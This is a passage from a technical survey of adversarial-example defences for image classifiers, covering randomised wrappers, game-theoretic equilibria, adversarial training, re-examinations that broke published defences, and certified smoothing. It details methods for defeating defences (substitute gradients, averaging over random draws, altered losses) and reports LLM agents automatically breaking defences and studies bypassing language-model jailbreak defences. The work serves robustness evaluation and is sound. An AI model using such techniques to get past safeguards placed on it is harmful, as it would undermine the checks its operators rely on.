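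For a single image, a perturbation that fools one wrapper succeeds half the time, and a perturbation that fools both always succeeds. If the attacker can choose the best perturbation for each image, the error rate under a fair choice is

$$\tfrac12\,P(\text{some perturbation fools at least one wrapper}) + \tfrac12\,P(\text{one perturbation fools both}).$$

Suppose the operator picks one of two wrappers at random, with equal probability, and the same 90% of images are vulnerable behind each. If no single perturbation fools both wrappers, the error rate under attack is 45%. If a single perturbation fools both for 70% of images, the error rate is 80%. If this is true for all the vulnerable images, the error rate is 90%, the same as without randomising. Randomising therefore helps only if some vulnerable images need a different perturbation for each wrapper.

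Choosing at random between two defences, A and B, can even increase the error rate. If A is vulnerable on 50% of images and B on 90%, and every vulnerable image behind A has a perturbation that also fools B, choosing each with equal probability gives an error rate of 70%, compared with 50% for A alone.

As with diffusion purifiers, the benefit shrinks if the attacker can try again. In the original example, the operator will almost certainly draw A at least once in ten submissions, which brings the success rate of the attack built for A back to about 90%. The operator could fix the draw for each account, or compute it from the image and a secret key, but then the attacker can open another account or change one pixel to get a new draw.

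### Equilibria in theory

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that no equilibrium exists if neither side randomises and the attacker incurs a small penalty for changing images. The penalty grows with either the share of images changed or the average size of the change. Without it, the attacker could perturb every image even where this achieves nothing, which can produce a trivial equilibrium.

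The proof follows the two sides' best responses. An attacker who is penalised for changing images pushes those near the decision boundary across it and leaves the rest unchanged. This removes one class from a strip along its own side of the boundary. Even a few images of the other class then form a majority in the strip, so the defender does better to assign the strip to that other class. But this moves the boundary, so the attack is no longer the best response.

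The theorem covers two-class problems and lets the defender choose any classifier with a continuous score, whereas a wrapper leaves the classifier fixed. Keeping the classifier fixed matters little if the wrapper is flexible enough, because the wrapper could classify the image itself and pass on a stock picture of that class.

Pinot and colleagues concluded that an attack designed to work on any unknown classifier is always worse than one designed for the classifier in use. An attacker facing a defender who does not randomise therefore gains something from knowing the defence, though the theorem does not quantify the gain.

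They also proved that a random mixture can beat any single classifier. The defender takes the original classifier, adds a second one that is the best response to the optimal attack on the first, and gives the original more than half the weight. In their drawn example, an attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points. Moving the boundary stops five of these attacks and allows four new ones, which leaves seven. A fair mixture makes six of the old attacks succeed only half the time and adds three new ones that also succeed half the time, for an average of

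$$8 - 6 \times \tfrac12 + 3 \times \tfrac12 = 6.5.$$

Their experiments show a much larger gain, but the figures do not add up. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they report 55% accuracy under an adaptive attack for a mixture of two classifiers, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on attacked images. The mixture uses a classifier trained in that same way 80% of the time. Suppose the attacker ignores the second classifier and reuses the attack that left the single one with 42%. Even if the second classifier labelled every image correctly, the mixture's accuracy would be at most

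$$0.8 \times 42\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 53.6\%.$$

For their Euclidean attack with a budget of 0.8, the same calculation gives at most 48%, but they report 53%. If the first classifier was no more robust than the baseline, their adaptive attack was weaker than one that ignores part of the defence, and the true gain from mixing is smaller than reported.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that an equilibrium exists when both sides can randomise. Their example puts every image on a number line. Half of the images belong to the negative class and lie at 0. The other half belong to the positive class and are split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move each image by at most 1. One classifier labels everything below −1/2 positive, and another labels everything above 1/2 positive.

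Each classifier is wrong on a quarter of the images without an attack and on all of them under attack. If one of the two is chosen at random with equal probability, the attacker can move every positive image to 0, where both classifiers are wrong. But the attacker can move a negative image either to −1, where only the first classifier is wrong, or to 1, where only the second is. Half of the attacks on negative images fail on average, so the error rate under attack falls from 1 to 3/4.

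If the defender knew that the attacker always moved negative images to 1, the defender could use only the first classifier and lower the error rate to 1/2. An attacker who chooses the direction by coin toss removes this option. The error rate then stays at 3/4, three times the rate without an attacker. An equilibrium ends the sequence of moves but can still leave the defender with a poor result.

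The general theorem states that, when both sides randomise,

$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] \;=\; \max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}],$$

where $\mu$ is the defender's distribution over classifiers and $Q$ is any distribution of images that the attacker can produce within the budget. The loss has to be bounded and meet a continuity condition, which classification error does for ordinary neural networks. The defender may have any set of classifiers to choose from, including one fixed classifier behind several wrappers. With a finite set the equilibrium is exact, and otherwise the defender can come as close to it as they like.

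Because the two sides of the equation are equal, the order of moves no longer matters. An attacker who has never seen the defence, but knows the distribution of images and has unlimited computing power, can do as much damage as one who knows the defender's probabilities. A defender who plays the best mixture therefore gains nothing by hiding its design. Secrecy helps other defenders partly because they are not playing the best mixture.

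Finding that mixture is the hard part. Meunier and colleagues start with equal weights on $L$ classifiers and repeat three steps:

1. Compute the best attack on the current mixture.
2. Measure each classifier's loss under that attack.
3. Shift weight away from the classifiers with the highest losses.

After $T$ rounds, the best mixture found so far is within

$$2\delta + \frac{2M\sqrt{L}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

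of the optimum, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $\delta$ limits the error in the losses measured in step 2. With two classifiers, a maximum loss of 1 and 10,000 rounds, the second term is about 0.03. But the exact attack is usually too hard to compute. If a weak attack makes the losses wrong by 0.1, the guarantee loosens by 0.2. The theory thus depends on a strong attack just as much as an ordinary robustness test does.

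Mixtures of networks brought only small gains on real images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, mixtures of two to four networks were just over one percentage point more accurate under attack than a single network trained on attacked images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four.

### The limits of random preprocessing

A wrapper that changes each image at random is a mixture of wrappers, one for each possible draw. Having many possible draws gives no protection if one perturbation defeats them all. For example, a wrapper for the earlier two-pixel classifier, which computes $3a + 4b$, might multiply $a$ by a random number $k$ between 0 and 1. This gives infinitely many versions, but the image $(-0.04, -0.07)$, which is within the earlier budget of 1.1, gets a negative score from every one because both of its values are negative.

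Choosing at random between two very different rectifiers, one that sets $a$ to 0 and one that sets $b$ to 1, works better on this image. The attacker can fool the first within the budget, but fooling the second would take a change of more than 1.5, so the attack succeeds only half the time. However, the second rectifier also gives a positive score to $(-0.2, -1)$, an ordinary negative image, and this inaccuracy is part of the reason the two rectifiers fail on different inputs.

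Operators of random wrappers also need every draw to give the right label on clean images, so they choose changes that the classifier tolerates or train it to tolerate them. This makes the draws behave alike, so they are more likely to fail under the same attack. Wang and colleagues found in transfer tests that even purifiers of quite different designs share many weaknesses, although two wrappers could in principle agree on every clean image and still fail on different perturbations.

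### Training against the next move

A defender who has to commit first can still prepare for later attacks, for example by training on several kinds of attack and hoping that the next one resembles them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, trained a wrapper to keep only what different attacks leave unchanged. An encoder turns the image into a list of features, and a second network tries to tell from these which attack altered the image. The encoder learns features that prevent this, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. The attacked images come from a fixed set, though, so the wrapper never trains on perturbations computed against itself.

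Min-max training removes that restriction. Mądry and colleagues used it for classifiers, and the version for a wrapper is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\rho\| \leq \epsilon} L\big(C(R_\theta(x+\rho)), y\big)\Big].$$

At each training step, the defender attacks the current wrapper and classifier together, then adjusts the wrapper's weights $\theta$ to reduce the damage. In practice, the defender approximates the maximum over all perturbations in the budget with a short run of projected gradient descent, which makes every training step take several times more computation.

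Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, showed why wrappers need such training. They put several wrappers in front of classifiers that had already been trained on attacked images, then attacked each pair with full knowledge of both parts. The older wrappers made the classifiers much less robust. Preprocessing increased the average total absolute difference between attacked and clean images from 7.51 to 18.68, so in effect the attacker used the wrapper to make a larger change than the attack's limit allowed.

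Retraining the older wrappers on attacks against the full system helped, but the retrained wrappers still reduced robustness. The new method therefore also changes the loss. For each image, it finds a perturbation that disturbs the responses of a middle layer as much as possible. Then, keeping the classifier's weights fixed, it trains the wrapper to bring the pixels back towards the clean image, restore the layer's responses and recover the true label.

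The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 for one of the robust classifiers, which was not used to train the new wrapper. The budget is 8/255. The Wasserstein attack in the last column is based on how far brightness moves across the image.

| Wrapper | Clean images | Projected gradient descent | Wasserstein attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.38 | 43.29 | 24.39 |
| APE-GAN, a generative restorer | 82.54 | 27.35 | 14.17 |
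| Liao's denoiser | 82.64 | 7.86 | 6.97 |
| Naseer's purifier | 82.43 | 13.71 | 5.01 |
| New wrapper, trained with a fixed classifier | 83.65 | 41.65 | 22.07 |
| New wrapper, trained together with a classifier | 82.45 | 43.89 | 24.86 |

Training a wrapper against attacks that target it removes nearly all of the harm that older wrappers did, but adds almost no protection. With a fixed classifier, the new wrapper is slightly worse under attack than no wrapper, and the version trained together with a classifier gains only 0.6 points. On two other robust classifiers, both versions are slightly worse than no wrapper under projected gradient descent. An attacker can still cause more than half of all images to be misclassified within the budget, and about three-quarters with the Wasserstein attack.

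Zhou and colleagues tested only classifiers that were already robust. A wrapper could add more robustness to an ordinary classifier, which has almost none of its own, but their results do not show how much of that gain min-max training could provide. The theory from Pinot's group also suggests that such training has no natural end point, because the best attack changes whenever the decision boundary does.

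### Automating the attacker's move

Running an attack on an image classifier was always automatic, but a person had to adapt it to each defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes the best approach as having a human write some code and then run it. Language models can now write part of that code, so adapting an attack takes less human effort.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents, language models that can write and run programs on their own, can break defences. It includes 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers, including purifiers and detectors, and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed versions of the images within a set limit on the perturbation. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the perturbed images is less than half its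 accuracy on unperturbed ones.

The agent works through four steps. Of the 51 research implementations, the most successful model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

1. It ran the defence on an image and obtained scores for 31.
2. It made the whole defence differentiable for 22.
3. It carried out a one-step gradient attack on 13.
4. It broke 11 with projected gradient descent.

Many failures came from ordinary programming problems. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version does not have. These defences survived because their code is old, so their survival is not evidence of robustness.

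The model also made errors in the attack itself. In one case, it replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. It never found the right fix for defences with misleading gradients, although human experts had known how to handle such gradients since 2018.

Each attempt cost between \$0.51 and \$3.74 in model fees. The cheapest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke about 13% of the research implementations, which works out at roughly \$4 per broken defence, excluding the graphics processor.

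A later version of the study, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), added newer models. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations on its own, and the best combination of agents broke 37%. That combination broke 87% of the simplified defences, so untidy code still accounted for much of the difficulty.

The agents' limitations do not account for all of the remaining 63%, because a defence that keeps more than half of its clean accuracy under the best possible attack can never count as broken. The hardened network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, stayed just above that threshold in their twenty-step attack. But all the models in both versions date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents can probably break more. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since devised attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 published methods.

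Defenders can use the same agents to test a wrapper before releasing it and repeat the test after every change. But a failed attack may only mean that the agent could not get the code to run. An operator who finds a weakness also has to retrain the wrapper, check its accuracy on clean inputs and deploy it again. The falling cost matters most for published wrappers that no expert has taken the time to attack, since trying an agent on each now costs a few dollars.

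## Why claimed robustness so often fails on re-examination

Most published robustness figures come from the people who designed the defence. When other researchers attack the same system, its accuracy usually falls far below the original figure. Athalye and Carlini, for example, reduced the accuracy of two published wrappers to 0%. These gaps come mostly from ordinary mistakes in the original testing, and a few simple checks can expose many of them.

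### The record

Five re-examinations published between 2018 and 2025 cover 44 defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examines nine from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) covers thirteen chosen from ICLR and two similar conferences. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce and colleagues, 2022) re-tests nine that adjust the input or the network for each image, including some purifiers.

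Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, attacked one defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which combines a network's internal responses to noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tested twelve defences meant to stop users or third parties from making a language model misbehave.

| Re-examination | Year | Defences | Claimed | Remained |
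|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | 2018 | 9 | Robustness to an attacker with full access | Six failed completely and one partly; two held |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 2020 | 13 | Robust accuracy or detection, mostly after adaptive tests | All fell; most were no better than an undefended network |
| Croce and colleagues | 2022 | 9 | Extra robustness from adjusting to each input | Five were well below 50% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
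| Zhang and colleagues | 2024 | 1 | 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | 4% |
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | 2025 | 12 | Attack success near zero for most | Attack success above 90% for most |

The rows use different data and measures, so they do not show a trend. A lack of testing against adaptive attacks cannot explain the failures. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested against such attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The same researchers still broke the thirteen defences they examined, using only well-known techniques.

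The language-model study followed each defence's original test procedure but replaced the attacks with automated searches and human testers, including more than 500 participants in an online competition. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defence. The study concludes that testing in the newer field of language-model defences is worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

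### Attacks older than the defence

The simplest mistake is to compute perturbations on the bare classifier and then check that the wrapper removes them. The Robust Sparse Fourier Transform, a defence from 2018, was tested this way. The defence keeps only the strongest coefficients of an image's discrete cosine transform, rebuilds the image from them, and passes the result to a classifier trained on rebuilt images. In its threat model, the attacker may change a limited number of pixels by any amount.

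The defence's designers reported more than 75% accuracy on handwritten digits with 55 changed pixels. Tramèr and colleagues immediately doubted this, because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make a person read a different digit. They combined the defence's input transform and the classifier into one function and ran an existing attack on it. The attack succeeded after changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended network.

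Some designers test their defence with an adaptive attack that broke an earlier one, but don't modify the attack to suit the new defence. The test looks adaptive, even though the attack was designed before the defence existed.

### A loss that leaves out part of the defence

An attack can take the whole system into account and still aim at the wrong quantity. The Odds are Odd, a detector from 2019, adds random noise $\eta$ to an image and checks how the classifier's scores $z$ change. For the predicted label $y$ and any other label $i$, it computes

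$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[z_i(x+\eta) - z_y(x+\eta)\big] + \big[z_y(x) - z_i(x)\big]$$

and rejects the image if the sum is too large. The second bracket is the predicted label's lead without noise. The first is the same lead with noise, counted negatively.

Suppose the detector rejects an image when noise reduces the predicted label's lead by more than 3. An ordinary image has a lead of 5 without noise and 4 with it, a drop of 1, so it passes. Projected gradient descent makes the classifier extremely confident in a wrong label, perhaps with a lead of 20 that noise cuts to 8. That is a drop of 12, so the detector rejects the image. The detector also catches an attack that stops just past the decision boundary. The wrong label's lead may be only 0.1, but noise puts another label ahead by 5, a drop of 5.1.

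The designers' strongest test averaged projected gradient descent over many noise draws. This makes the wrong label survive the noise but still drives the confidence far above normal. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and minimised

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

so that the attacked image received ordinary scores. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the attacks, compared with the 71.4% its designers had claimed. When the attackers also averaged the new loss over noise, the detector caught none.

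A loss can also rise without bringing the attacker closer to success. In Asymmetrical Adversarial Training (2020), each class has its own detector network, and the system returns the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack maximized a loss equal to the highest score among the wrong classes. Adding 5 to all ten scores would increase that loss by 5 and leave the label unchanged.

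Tramèr and colleagues reduced this defence's accuracy from 55% to 37% by choosing one wrong class at a time and increasing its lead over every other class. They had expected the defence to resist their attacks because its design was simple and its original tests were otherwise sound.

### Masked gradients

Gradient masking leaves the adversarial inputs in place but hides the direction towards them. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for cases in which the design itself causes the masking, and distinguish three types:

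- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because a step is not differentiable or is numerically unstable.
- **Stochastic gradients** change with the defence's random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** shrink to nothing or grow out of control when a defence runs a network many times in sequence.

Attackers handle the first with substitute gradients and the second by averaging over draws, as described earlier. For the third, they can avoid differentiating the rectifier $R$ by finding a function $h$ whose outputs $R$ leaves unchanged, so that $R(h(u)) = h(u)$, and searching over $u$.

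Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with the closest image its generator can make, suits this method because the generator can serve as $h$. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged and so provide no protection. The actual search for the closest image is imperfect and alters them, which is why the final attack, using a substitute gradient, succeeded only 45% of the time.

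Masking can come from arithmetic alone. One of the thirteen defences, from *Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy* (2020), produces scores near 0 for the predicted class and near −200 for the rest. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a wrong label's score is the probability of that label, here about

$$e^{-200} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-87}.$$

The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the derivative to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing the scores by a constant doesn't change any label, but it lowered the measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. The classifier picks the class whose target vector lies closest to the image's features, so Tramèr's team then dropped the cross-entropy loss and minimised that distance directly, which brought accuracy below 0.5%.

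k-Winners-Take-All, another of the thirteen, masks gradients deliberately. In every layer it keeps the largest outputs and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which outputs survive, so the loss jumps between flat steps, and the gradient describes only the current step. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image to find the overall slope. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for an ordinary network.

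The designers had also combined the defence with adversarial training, the min-max training on attacked images that Mądry and colleagues proposed. They reported 50.0% accuracy for that version, which the new attack reduced to 0.16%. The same masking had probably weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist effective perturbations.

### Too few steps or random draws

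Ensemble Diversity, from 2019, trains several networks to disagree about the less likely labels. Its designers reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Their attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a brightness value starting from the clean image could reach the edge of the budget only if its gradient kept the same sign at every step.

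Tramèr and colleagues kept the defence as it was and improved the attack in stages.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times | 7% |
| A different attack added, which starts from a misclassified image | 5% |
| The added attack repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

The designers ran many attacks, but several were nearly the same. One differed from projected gradient descent only in its starting point. Running similar attacks adds little evidence of robustness, because they tend to fail for the same reason.

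An attack on a randomized wrapper also needs to average gradients over enough random draws at each step. ME-Net drops a random share of an image's pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers restarted their attack several times but used the gradient from only one draw at each step. Under that attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 35%. Averaging over 40 draws at each step reduced it to 15%.

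The Mixup Inference paper tested its defence, which blends each image with randomly chosen others, by computing several perturbations separately and averaging them only at the end. This attack left about 57% accuracy. When Tramèr's team ran each step of the attack through the full blending process, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

### Stopping when the attack fails

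High accuracy under attack looks the same whether the defence works or the attack has a fault. Designers have little reason to look for a fault once they get the result they hoped for, so Carlini and colleagues urge them to then try as hard as possible to break their own defence.

The designers of one ICLR 2018 defence argued themselves out of doing this. Their wrapper resizes an image to a random width from 299 to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a frame 331 pixels wide. This allows

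$$\sum_{r=299}^{330} (332-r)^2 = 12{,}528$$

different outcomes. They attacked a small fixed set of these, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". But an attacker does not have to try every outcome. Athalye and colleagues averaged over fresh random draws at each step, and accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

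The PixelDefend paper likewise ruled out an attack through the whole system, because it would take too much computation and the gradients would vanish. The paper claimed 46% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. An attack that used a substitute gradient avoided both problems and reduced accuracy to 9%.

Sometimes designers test a defense with a different attack from the one they name. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* (2019) reported that projected gradient descent succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% with another loss. Tramèr's team found the large gap odd and read the code. The attack changed each pixel in proportion to the gradient instead of by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign. When the classifier is confident, the cross-entropy gradient can be as small as $10^{-5}$, so these steps hardly change the image. The designers said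 this step rule was intentional.

Publication makes the problem worse because defences that pass their own tests are more likely to be published. Suppose 5 out of 100 new defences are robust, and a weak test passes all 5 along with 19 of the other 95. If only those 24 are published, most of the published claims of robustness would be wrong, even though the test caught four out of five bad defences.

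### What a failed attack proves

One successful perturbation proves that an image is vulnerable, while a failed search proves nothing about the perturbations it did not reach. Let $c_a(x)$ be 1 if the system still labels image $x$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ images, the true robust accuracy $A^*$ satisfies

$$A^* \;\leq\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a c_a(x_i) \;\leq\; \min_a \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_a(x_i).$$

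The right-hand side is the accuracy under the single most effective attack. The middle term counts an image as correct only if it is classified correctly under every attack, so it is a tighter upper limit on $A^*$. Adding attacks can lower either figure but never raise it, and neither gives a lower limit on $A^*$.

### Diagnostic checks

Some results cannot occur if an attack is working properly. Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues recommend looking for them.

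| What should happen | What it means if it does not |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows | The attack fails even when it could replace the whole image |
| A larger budget never raises accuracy | The search is getting stuck |
| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | The attack stopped too early |
| Many steps do more damage than one | The repeated steps lead into a dead end |
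| An attack with full access beats transfer and query attacks | The gradients are masked |
| A gradient attack beats random noise | The gradients are masked, or the system itself is erratic |
| An adaptive attack beats an unaware one | The attack is poorly adapted to the defence |

The first check is whether accuracy falls to chance or below when the attacker's budget is half the brightness range. That budget is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a deterministic system must give them all one label, which is right for about one image in ten on CIFAR-10. Error Correcting Codes, an ensemble defence from 2019, reported nearly 40% accuracy at this budget. The paper argued against gradient masking because accuracy fell as the budget grew, but accuracy that never reaches zero suggests that gradients are being masked.

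Tramèr and colleagues found that the code applied a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients unstable. They removed the chain and strengthened the attack with a different loss and repeated runs. Accuracy at 8/255 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

Thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR 2018 defences, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy against its designers' attack with full access, but only 67% against perturbations computed on another network. An attacker with full access could use those same perturbations and should never do worse, so the designers' attack was too weak. Athalye's team used a smooth substitute for the encoding and reduced accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone.

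Random noise revealed a different kind of fault in one of the thirteen defences, a generative classifier. A few thousand random perturbations brought its accuracy on handwritten digits below 50%. This happened because the classifier's own randomness made it mislabel even an unchanged image 5–10% of the time, so anyone could defeat it by submitting the same picture repeatedly.

The number of steps an attack needs depends on the system. Carlini and colleagues say that gradient attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of one brightness level each, whereas query attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. Lin and colleagues extended their web-shop attack for this reason, and also tested whether accuracy rose with the budget.

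A defence can pass every check and still not work. *The Odds are Odd* showed no clear warning signs because the attack in its evaluation was well executed but aimed at the wrong quantity. Carlini and colleagues expect some useless defences to pass every check on their list.

### Finding the fault in a results table

Suppose a wrapper's designers publish the following results for a ten-class task. The wrapper has no random steps, and all the gradient attacks go through both the wrapper and the classifier.

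| Attack | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91% |
| Random noise | 8/255 | 89% |
| Transfer attack from the bare classifier | 8/255 | 76% |
| Gradient attack, one step | 8/255 | 72% |
| Gradient attack, 100 steps | 8/255 | 58% |
| Gradient attack, 200 steps | 8/255 | 58% |
| Gradient attack, 200 steps | 16/255 | 34% |
| Gradient attack, 200 steps | 128/255 | 0% |
| Query attack, labels only | 8/255 | 41% |

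Much of this looks reassuring. Accuracy falls to zero as the perturbation budget grows, 100 attack steps lower it more than one step does, and another 100 don't lower it further. The gradient attack also lowers accuracy more than either noise or the transfer attack.

In the last row, accuracy is 41% against an attacker who sees only labels but 58% against one who has every weight and the same budget. The gradient attack is therefore missing perturbations that work, so the designers cannot claim 58% robust accuracy. Its result did not change after 200 steps, but that would also happen if the search were stuck.

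The true figure could be far below 41%, because the two attacks may succeed on different images. Both sets of surviving images lie within the 91% that the system labels correctly without an attack. They must therefore overlap on at least

$$58\% + 41\% - 91\% = 8\%$$

of the images, and can overlap on at most 41%. The designers should report the actual overlap, then study the images that only the query attack defeated. If the wrapper rounds brightness values, for example, a substitute gradient may defeat those images too, along with others that neither attack reached.

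### How far the record can be trusted

Athalye and colleagues tested all nine ICLR 2018 defences whose designers claimed, without a proof, that they were robust to attackers with full access to the model. They left out two defences with proofs and one meant only for attackers without that access. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Testing the whole group largely avoided the bias of re-examining only defences that looked weak, so the high failure rate among that year's defences does not come from selection.

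The later samples are less representative. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas and skipped those they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. They reported the results for every defence they selected, and these show that many kinds of defence can fail. But because the sample was not random, it cannot establish what share of all defences would fail. Most defences are never re-examined this way. Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that re-examines defences for every ten that propose them.

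Adversarial training is the main exception to this pattern of failed claims. Two ICLR defences used it without relying on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye's team could not refute the claims for either. Mądry's version kept 47% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. The other, a variant, kept 15% at about half that size, close to its designers' figure of 16%. Both teams had tested their defences with strong attacks and claimed no more than the results supported.

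*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but says that it scales poorly to larger models, does not carry over to other types of perturbation and lowers clean accuracy. The robustness of adversarial training also doesn't show that a defence added to it helps. ME-Net combined with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy under attack, whereas the same network with adversarial training alone kept over 40%. Evaluations of a wrapper around an adversarially trained classifier therefore need to report the classifier's robust accuracy without the wrapper.

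The strength of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) repeats their advice to design each attack by hand. Two defences with the same reported accuracy may therefore have faced attackers of very different skill. The work is also slow. Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them.

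This makes high accuracy figures less trustworthy, but not low ones, because anyone can check a successful attack by running the perturbed images through the system. Tramèr's team offered their attacks to the designers before publication, and the designers of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked.

### Standard test suites

Standard attack suites make results depend less on the tester's skill. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, runs four attacks with preset settings and counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four. Two are forms of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. A third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and uses only the classifier's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

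One of the gradient attacks replaces cross-entropy with

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this loss unchanged, so a designer can no longer weaken the attack merely by making the scores larger. The suite thus deals with several of the causes above: badly chosen step sizes, near-identical attacks and some forms of gradient masking. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank classifiers under the same budget, which makes their results much easier to compare.

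Wrappers fit RobustBench badly because it is meant for classifiers that have useful gradients, give the same output every time and do not run an optimisation loop for each input. JPEG compression fails the first condition, diffusion purifiers with fresh noise fail the second, and Defense-GAN fails the third. A classifier's high rank therefore does not show how robust it is behind one of these wrappers.

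AutoAttack will run on many wrappers, but its result depends on the gradients it receives. If a rectifier rounds its output, the three gradient-based attacks may get no useful gradient. That leaves only Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, and Carlini and colleagues note that randomness is the most common reason gradient-free attacks fail. AutoAttack has a version for random defences that averages over draws, but the tester still has to choose it and supply correct gradients. If the gradients are inaccurate, this version can badly overestimate robustness, as the tests of DiffPure showed.

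AutoAttack alone is not enough to test a detector, because it optimizes images to be misclassified but not to pass as ordinary inputs. A detector may catch nearly all of AutoAttack's images and still miss those of an attacker who includes the detector in the loss.

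## What can be proved about cleaning and detecting

A proof can give a lower bound on a system's robust accuracy, which failed attacks cannot do. For one kind of wrapper, researchers have proved that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label, even if the attacker knows the whole design and every weight.

### Voting over noisy copies

The method is called randomised smoothing. The operator makes many copies of the incoming image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. If $f$ is the original system, the smoothed one is

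$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Earlier work had proved loose guarantees for this method. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight one. If $f$ gives the top label to noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, then $g$ returns that label for every image within a Euclidean distance of

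$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For 0.99 it gives 2.33, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a label that wins 99% of the votes has a certified radius of 1.16.

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, which can be random or a network of any size. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the "black-box" property and notes that smoothing therefore applies to any classifier without modification. In particular, $f$ can be a rectifier followed by a classifier.

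The certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same, so the label may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. This share is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

An operator can also use the certificate on an image that someone may already have perturbed. If the radius around the received image is larger than the attacker's budget, the clean image lies within that radius and would get the same label.

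### Why the guarantee covers every attack

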